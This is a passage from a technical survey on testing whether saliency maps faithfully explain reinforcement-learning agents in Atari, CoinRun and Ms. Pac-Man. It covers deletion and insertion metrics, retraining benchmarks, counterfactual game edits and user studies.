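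Rosynski and colleagues' better evidence comes from debugging. One of their networks scored over 3,000 points, so its rewards did not reveal a fault. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates state value, where the researchers found two programming mistakes. The maps were useful, and they must have depended on the network to some extent, but they did not explain individual actions. Grad-CAM can target a particular action, and the researchers expected it to highlight the fish the agent was approaching or avoiding, but they found no sign of this.

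Guided backpropagation may also be worth retesting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Atari screens also contain many objects, so the method might pass for agents too, but this would need to be tested.

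### Deleting and inserting features

The other common test checks whether a map's ranking predicts what happens when features disappear. In a *deletion* test, a program replaces the most salient features with some fill-in, runs the network, records the output, and continues down the ranking. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion* test starts with everything replaced and restores the most salient features first, so the output should rise quickly. The input at step k is

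$$s_k = s \odot m_k + r \odot (1 - m_k)$$

where m_k is 1 for the features that are visible and 0 for the rest, and r contains the fill-in values. The map's score is the area under the curve of outputs. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) applies both tests to reinforcement-learning policies, with a different r for each environment.

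A variant removes the salient features while the agent plays and measures how much its performance drops. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as common practice. The variant tests the agent's play over many steps rather than a single decision.

### Five methods on four Atari games

The 2022 journal version of Huber and colleagues' benchmark applies the weight test and an insertion test to Atari agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five perturbation methods:

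- **Occlusion** covers a small square with a plain colour and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
- **The blur method** is Greydanus and colleagues', with Q-values in place of logits.
- **SARFA** uses either blurred or black circles. This version of the benchmark defines its K term correctly.
- **LIME** fits its linear model to the agent's outputs for screens with different patches of similar pixels blackened.
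- **RISE** covers random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when it is visible.

The blur method did badly in the weight test because its maps changed much less than occlusion's when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. They tried replacing the blurred circles with black ones, which made little difference. Measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, solved the problem, so the formula was at fault rather than the blur.

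Some algebra shows why. The output layer calculates each Q-value as a weighted sum of the activity h in the last hidden layer. If a blur changes this activity by Δh, the score is

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \sum_a (w_a \cdot \Delta h)^2$$

where w_a contains the output weights for action a. If these weights are random, the sum is on average proportional to the squared length of Δh. The map then mostly shows how much each patch disturbs the hidden layer, which has nothing to do with the output weights. For a single action, w_a · Δh can be positive, negative or zero for a disturbance of the same size, so new weights give a new map.

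LIME also had a suspicious result, but only on a similarity measure that compares edges. This probably isn't a real failure, because all of LIME's maps for a screen use the same patches and so have edges in the same places.

Before the insertion test, Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings, including patch sizes and blur radii from 1 to 10 pixels. They chose the settings that did best on the same test in ten varied states from Ms. Pac-Man, whereas researchers often adjust settings until the maps look reasonable. They allowed at most three seconds per map, which ruled out the best setting for occlusion, a one-pixel patch that took 11 seconds.

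The final test used 1,000 states from each game. It started from either a black screen or random noise and revealed about 1.2% of the pixels at a time. Huber and colleagues tracked the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions from the chosen action's.

No method did best on every test. The results depended partly on whether the test measured the value of the state or the choice of action. Occlusion and RISE were better for the state's value, and SARFA was better for the choice of action. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the other methods frequently highlighted the score display, which is a good indicator of how well the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted it. Breakout was an exception, with LIME ahead on most measures.

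### The same fill-in in the map and the test

The fill-in was the other deciding factor. The table shows the insertion scores for Ms. Pac-Man (higher is better). The last row is for maps made of random numbers.

| Map | Q-value, black start | Q-value, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
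| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Black occlusion has the best Q-value score when the test starts from a black screen, but does worse than a random map when it starts from noise. The results are exactly reversed for grey occlusion. The agent and the states are the same in both tests, so these scores mainly measure whether the map and the test use similar replacement pixels. Grey probably does well on the noise test because random pixel values average to grey.

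Huber and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem. They rejected deletion because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. But insertion also runs the agent on screens that never occur in the game. The agents sometimes gave a completely black or noisy screen a higher value than the real one.

A good score is still informative. The background in Ms. Pac-Man is black, so a black patch deletes an object, and a map made with black patches should predict what happens when objects disappear. Huber and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on the question you want to use the map to answer. That is sensible, but the insertion test can't settle the prior question of whether the agent's response to a blackened screen explains what it does on a normal one.

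### Redundant features

Correlated features cause a similar problem. Suppose a Pong agent's output for "up" is 1 when the whole screen is visible and 0 when it is all hidden. Either the ball or the opponent's paddle is enough for an output of 0.8, and the agent's own paddle adds another 0.2.

| Feature | Output with only this feature hidden | Output with only this feature visible |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.0 | 0.8 |
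| Opponent's paddle | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Agent's own paddle | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A map made by hiding one feature at a time gives the ball and the opponent's paddle a score of zero and ranks the agent's own paddle first. The first step of a deletion test is the same calculation, so the test repeats the map's error and does not reveal it.

Later steps can reveal the mistake, because the output drops sharply once both the ball and the opponent's paddle are removed. But this improves a map's score only if the map ranks both of them highly. An insertion test correctly gives a high score to a map that ranks the ball first, but it gives the same score if that map leaves out the opponent's paddle.

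### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort deletion tests. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification therefore remained, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

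*RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR) removes the most salient pixels from every training and test image, retrains the network from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. By this measure, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking.

ROAR replaces one problem with another, because the retrained network isn't the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

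ROAR's retraining is a bigger problem for agents than for classifiers, because a retrained agent plays differently and visits different states, while a classifier's photographs stay the same. The new agent can also learn to use features that the old one ignored. In Delfosse and colleagues' Pong experiments, agents trained without the opponent's position played as well as the original agents, which had relied on it. ROAR would probably count the opponent's paddle as unimportant and penalise a map that correctly highlighted it, because retraining measures how much useful information is left in the input rather than which features the original policy uses.

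### Better fill-in

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another flaw in ROAR. The shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. They trained a classifier on only the masks, which show where pixels are missing. For one saliency method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. The same could happen in Pong, where a black square over the ball would still show exactly where the ball is, so a retrained agent could follow the square.

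Rong and colleagues proposed an alternative, *RemOve And Debias* (ROAD), which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, making the removed area hard to spot. They ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0 with a fixed fill-in and about 0.6 with ROAD. Retraining made little difference to the rankings under ROAD, so they dropped it and cut the computing time by about 99%.

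ROAD is much more suitable for agents because it skips retraining and so tests the original policy. However, Rong and colleagues tested it on photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In Pong, replacing the tiny ball's pixels with an average of their neighbours would erase the ball and leave a rally without one, which is another off-distribution state.

More generally, a map's score on either test can improve without the map gaining any information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD.

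The likely reason is that smooth maps remove whole regions, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained classifier reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network. This bias would probably favour Greydanus and colleagues' smooth maps over gradient maps.

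### Building in a known answer

All these tests are substitutes for knowing what the network uses. For image classifiers, researchers can alter the data so that a network has to use an artificial feature, then check whether the map highlights it. Huber and colleagues doubt that this method transfers easily to agents, because there is no ready-made dataset to alter and it isn't clear how an agent that plans over many steps should respond to an artificial feature.

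Designers can sometimes arrange the game so that a reward depends on a single cue and no other feature reveals that cue. An agent that reliably earns the reward must be using the cue. But because no other feature can substitute for the cue, this method tests maps only where correlation can't distort them.

Maier and colleagues' rebuilt Atari console provides another kind of known answer. It exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 games they tested. As a warning, they cite an earlier study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to the console's processor chip and got results that looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor works.

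Maier and colleagues have so far traced how the joystick affects the screen, but they have not scored saliency methods or explained a trained agent. A method that succeeds on the console could still fail on a network, because knowing how Pong's code works doesn't reveal how an agent learned to play it.

### Criteria that disagree

Papers from 2026 still use different measures of faithfulness. Poolpol and colleagues found that the ranking of saliency methods for a breast-scan classifier changed with how they filled in the deleted patches. When they used a black far darker than any real scan, the best deletion score (lower is better) was 0.346, compared with 0.355 for a random map. When they instead made the network ignore the deleted patches, the best score was 0.336, compared with 0.512 for a random map.

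*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings. Two of them do so in the Pong example above. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output falls without the selected features, so the agent's own paddle scores higher than the ball. *Sufficiency* measures how well the selected features preserve the output by themselves, so the ball scores higher.

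Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure of faithfulness is mistaken. A highlighted ball could mean that the agent needs the ball or that the ball is enough, and a test can check only one of these claims at a time. They conclude that researchers should choose which claim to test based on the purpose of the explanation. Their detailed example is the notice a bank must send when it refuses credit. Neither their paper nor the one by Poolpol and colleagues tests a game-playing agent. Researchers testing such an agent must also choose between the Q-value and the advantage.

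Some measures are too easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey list one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which Shapley values do automatically, whichever fill-in they use. Madsen and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a faithful attribution must predict the effect of changing a feature and must rely only on changes included in the model's training. Huber and colleagues' agents were not trained on blackened or noisy screens, so their maps fail the second condition whatever their insertion scores. Wäldchen and colleagues' Connect Four tournament comes much closer to meeting it, because its agent was trained with hidden colours.

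Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, test game-playing agents but score written explanations instead of maps. They trained three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game, with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy's decision, proposes five changes to the state and predicts the action after each. A program then runs the policy on the changed states and counts the correct predictions.

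Five methods that write explanations without checking each claim against the policy scored between 0.14 and 0.20. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests doubtful claims before including them, scored 0.46. Part of this lead may come from the same circularity as in the Atari results, because one way the method checks claims is by editing the state, which is also how the benchmark scores them. Kim and colleagues note that some edited states may be invalid.

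## Testing a map's story by changing the game

A deletion test can show that an agent's output depends on a bright region of a saliency map, but people usually conclude more than that. In Breakout, they see a bright gap in the brick wall and decide that the agent is aiming the ball at it. The map contains no information about aiming, so this story needs a separate test. The most direct one is to change something in the game or the agent that would matter if the story were true, and see what happens.

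### Agents that copy from the screen

Saliency maps work best when they suggest a simple explanation of the agent's behavior and the agent has no legitimate reason to rely on the bright region. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding "hint pixels" to the top of Atari screens to mark the move an expert agent was most likely to make. They trained one group of agents to copy the expert with these hints on the screen, and a control group in the same way with random hints.

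Both groups scored at or above human level in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games because the cheating agents' maps highlighted the hints.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

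| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so seeing the agents a second time may explain some of the improvement. But the students who switched answers generally said it was because the cheating agent attended mainly to "the green dots", and 67.7% of all students identified the hints as that agent's main source of information.

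This task was unusually easy for a saliency map because no legitimate strategy needs the hint pixels. Any saliency there is suspicious, and the interpretation is only that the agent's output depends on those pixels. Redundancy could still have hidden the cheating, since the expert chose its moves from the same screen and the hints repeated information available elsewhere on it. Scrambling the hints during play would be a simple way to check whether the agent relies on them, as the maps suggest.

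### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tested their attributions by editing the agent. They trained an actor-critic agent on CoinRun, which generates a new level for every game, and used a gradient method called integrated gradients to explain its value estimate. They applied it to a hidden layer instead of to pixels. If a is the layer's activity on the current screen and F(a) is the value estimate that the rest of the network calculates from it, the scores are

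$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The method raises the layer's activity from zero to its actual level and adds up what each unit contributes along the way, so the scores sum to F(a) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues reduced these scores to a few main patterns and looked at the screens where each pattern was strongest. The patterns seemed to correspond to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

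If a pattern v really carries the information about buzzsaws, an agent without it should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it received

$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

which is the original activity with v removed. Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels it failed, by cause.

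| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is strong evidence because the prediction was specific. Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and left the other kinds about as rare as before. Enemies can turn around, which probably explains why the other edit also caused some failures with enemies moving right. Like a perturbed screen, edited activity may be something the later layers never received in training, but if that alone had caused the failures, they would have been of many different kinds.

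The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit had only about 40% of that effect. Further attempts reached about 50% before they damaged the agent's other skills. The agent must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution did not reveal.

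Correlated features also seem to have affected the scores. Buzzsaws sometimes raised the value estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network divides credit arbitrarily among features that appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. A network could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and its estimate would be about the same.

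Their edits tested the story about hazards but not the one about coins. When other researchers later moved the coin, this same agent ran past it.

### Changing pixels or changing the game

Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why saliency maps are a poor test of stories about behaviour:

$$\text{game state} \xrightarrow{\;F\;} \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{network} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{next game state}$$

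Most saliency methods change the pixels directly, bypassing F, the function that draws the screen. But people's stories are about balls, bricks and tunnels, so Atrey and colleagues argue that a test should change the game state and use F to draw the new screen. They distinguish three kinds of change by what else changes along with the pixels.

| Kind of change | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
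|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Different | Same | Mirroring the game |
| Fat-hand | Different | Different | Teleporting the player |

"Fat-hand" is a causal-modelling term for an intervention that alters more than its target. Blurring is a distortion, while masking an object can fall into either of the other two categories.

Whether a change to the game preserves a concept depends on how the concept is defined. Mirroring a Breakout wall preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the left". This ambiguity makes the results of such tests hard to interpret.

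### Forty-six claims and three experiments

To find out how researchers use saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the papers. Researchers treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on in all 46 claims, and also explained the agent's behaviour in 40. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

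In two of the three experiments, the researchers changed the game. Maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to its usual route. The agent left the pellet uneaten and made its usual moves. A Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which suited the triangular formation of enemy ships. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the far left and failed to clear the ships. In the other experiment, the researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched it play and found that it usually died of suffocation.

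Other claims were so vague that no experiment could prove them wrong. One was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and another was that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly passed enough cars. Eight of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including the claim that their Pong agent had overfit to its opponent.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

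Atrey and colleagues then tested three stories of their own. They ran agents trained with A2C in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with an editable game state. For each test, they made gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

In Breakout, a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind the bricks and earn points quickly. The saliency map of one frame strongly highlighted a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, the highlighted region should move with the tunnel.

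When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more salient. They also mirrored the wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, but neither change reproduced the original saliency pattern on the other side. They concluded that the tunnel and its position relative to the ball and paddle could not explain its high saliency, which depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

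### Changing the score in Amidar

The score display in Amidar was often as salient as the player's own character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have learned to use the score as a guide to where it is on its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the score in four ways:

- **Reset:** the score drops to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** the score changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
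- **Fixed:** the score stays at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- **Countdown:** the score starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score display stayed close to its normal course. The next table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency over the first 1,000 steps.

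| Change to the score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Countdown | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

These relationships are weak, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The main text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. The appendix is probably right, since a correlation of 0.119 over 1,000 steps would have about the p-value listed there. But successive steps of a game are not independent, so these p-values overstate the evidence. Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero and froze the reward whenever the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself.

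Changing only the score changed how well the agent played, so its play depends on the score, as the map suggested. But the map looked much the same whether or not the change hurt the agent's play, so it could not show how the agent used the score.

The drop in reward also doesn't prove that the agent used the score to navigate. In a normal game, the score matches the number of line segments the player has filled in. A score of 150 on a nearly empty board breaks that match, and the inconsistency alone may have disrupted the network's play.

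### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The remaining story was that the agent watches for nearby enemies to avoid them, based on an impression that enemies looked brighter on the map when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and object-masking saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames. The correlation was clearly significant for only two enemies, positive for one (0.119) and negative for the other (−0.275). They then moved enemies closer to the player or further away, which had almost no effect on saliency, so the impression was wrong for object-masking maps.

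The blur maps fit the story slightly better, although Atrey and colleagues describe them as showing no correlation either. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still had a significant correlation, of −0.126. That enemy also had the most data, so a weak effect for the others remains possible.

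Neither result shows whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. It could respond just as strongly to distant ones and still get out of the way in time. To test avoidance, someone would have to put an enemy in the agent's path and see whether the agent turned.

### What a changed map can refute

Changing the game state ensures that the game could draw the new screen, but the agent may never have seen anything like it. In Witty and colleagues' categories, a mirrored Breakout game is off-policy if another player could have dug the same tunnel on the other side. If shifting the bricks moves them off their normal grid, no player could reach the resulting state.

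Atrey and colleagues reason that the trained network is fixed, so if it represents tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel. This assumes that the network represents tunnels as we do. Breakout starts with the same wall every time, and an agent may nearly always dig in the same place. It could learn to aim at a gap there without learning about gaps elsewhere.

The changed map therefore refutes the story that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but not that it was aiming at this one. Atrey and colleagues write only that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". The failure of symmetry still matters, because people who hear that an agent "aims at tunnels" will expect it to aim at any tunnel.

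Hilton and colleagues offer a reason to expect such narrow learning in Atari games. They suggest that networks form interpretable features only if the training levels vary enough. For CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The researchers could sometimes guess which agent they were rating, so Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". But if it is right, an agent that always faces the same wall is unlikely to develop a general concept of a tunnel.

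Some further experiments could separate the possible explanations:

- **Mirror a game that has no tunnel.** If the agent plays badly there too, mirroring is the problem and the result says little about tunnels.
- **Fill the tunnel with bricks and leave everything else in place.** If the agent was aiming at the tunnel, its shots should change. A wall without a tunnel is familiar from earlier in the game.
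- **Record where the ball goes.** Atrey and colleagues measured how salient the moved tunnel was, not whether the agent hit the ball towards it.

Recording the shots is especially important because the story is about the agent's behaviour. It also avoids relying on a second saliency map, whose blurred or masked screens may be as misleading as those used to make the first.

*HackAtari* (2024) provides 50 game variations for this kind of test, across 16 Atari games. One is like LazyEnemy, the version of Pong in which the opponent stops following the ball. Blüml and colleagues favour simplifications that people adapt to easily, so that a drop in performance can't be due to a harder game. The drop could still be due to the game being unfamiliar, so a matching control, such as the mirrored game without a tunnel, is useful.

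### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim based on a saliency map in the same form:

> {concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}.

The explanation of the Breakout map has three parts: the bricks are salient, the agent has supposedly learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves its paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. The map provides evidence only for the first part. The third part, the agent's behaviour, is the easiest to test because anyone can observe it.

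A puzzle from Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man shows how the template can help. Several partly trained agents' maps highlighted the maze's corridors but not the ghosts or Pac-Man itself. Dots disappear as Pac-Man eats them, and Greydanus and colleagues thought that the agents were using the changed corridors to work out where Pac-Man was. In the template, this becomes:

> {Corridors} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to locate Pac-Man from where the trail of eaten dots ends}, resulting in {correct turns at junctions while eating dots}.

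The claim can now be tested without changing the game. When Pac-Man goes back through a corridor it has already cleared, the end of the trail no longer marks its position. If the claim is right, the agent should make more wrong turns there than in corridors that still have dots.

A researcher could also remove the dots from an extra corridor. Another player could have cleared it, so the state is valid. If the agent turns as if Pac-Man were at the end of the extra trail, the claim gains support, and if it plays normally, the claim is probably wrong. The corridor should be empty from the start of the game, because these agents have a memory and may otherwise remember the dots.

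The map was useful even without such a test. It prompted Greydanus and colleagues to look at the game's rewards, and they noticed that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it, which anyone can check without a map. Atrey and colleagues recommend this kind of use when they call saliency maps "an exploratory tool" and not an explanatory one.

### Whether maps help people understand agents

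Other studies have tested whether saliency maps help people describe, predict or compare agents. Their results are mostly weaker than the hint-pixel survey's. For example, object maps in Iyer and colleagues' study did not significantly improve people's predictions of Pac-Man's next move.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions about which object to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent predicted for each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Afterwards, the participants described how the agent made its decisions.

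People who saw both the maps and the bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The separate effect of the maps was less certain (p = 0.086) than that of the bars (p = 0.012). The maps and bars also seemed to help people notice different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. All eight who noticed that it put too much weight on avoiding harm to its own side had seen the bars.

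The participants also predicted each decision before they saw its explanation, so maps could help only through what people had learned from earlier decisions. No group's predictions improved over time, and no group was consistently best. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. The instructions may also have encouraged people to misread the maps by comparing them to "where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

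Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested whether maps add anything to a well-chosen video. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one with the normal rewards, one rewarded only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Their 133 participants watched short clips of each agent, either at typical moments or at moments when its choice mattered most, with or without saliency maps.

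Choosing important moments to show people significantly improved their ability to identify what mattered to each agent. Adding maps made no significant difference on any of the main measures. There were signs that maps helped people describe an agent's strategy in their own words, but only when combined with the important moments. Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. One participant wrote that they did not know whether an agent that looked around more would be better than one that focused on a small area.

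The most discouraging results for saliency maps come from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people an explanation of one decision at a time and asked which goal the agent had.

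| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With SARFA maps, people did no better than chance, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, the most common answer was eating dots.

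This was a hard test for SARFA, which explains a single action and was not designed to reveal a goal. The description of the next action has the same limitation and did little better than chance. But several of Atrey and colleagues' 46 claims show that people do read goals into saliency maps, and the study suggests that they are bad at it.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. People said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, but only 23.9% of those 188 were right. Across all four explanations, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. This weakens studies that rely on such ratings. For example, participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) gave explanations based on causal graphs an average rating of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents, but a high rating doesn't show that they understood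 correctly. Qian and colleagues ask people to rate their trust, but also test whether they can use a readable copy of the agent to work out its next action.

Most of these participants were not experts, but Gajcin and Dusparic classify saliency maps as explanations for developers and expert users. Puri and colleagues' SARFA maps did help experienced chess players solve puzzles. A fairer test would be to give developers several agents, some with a hidden fault, and ask them which change to the game would make each one fail.
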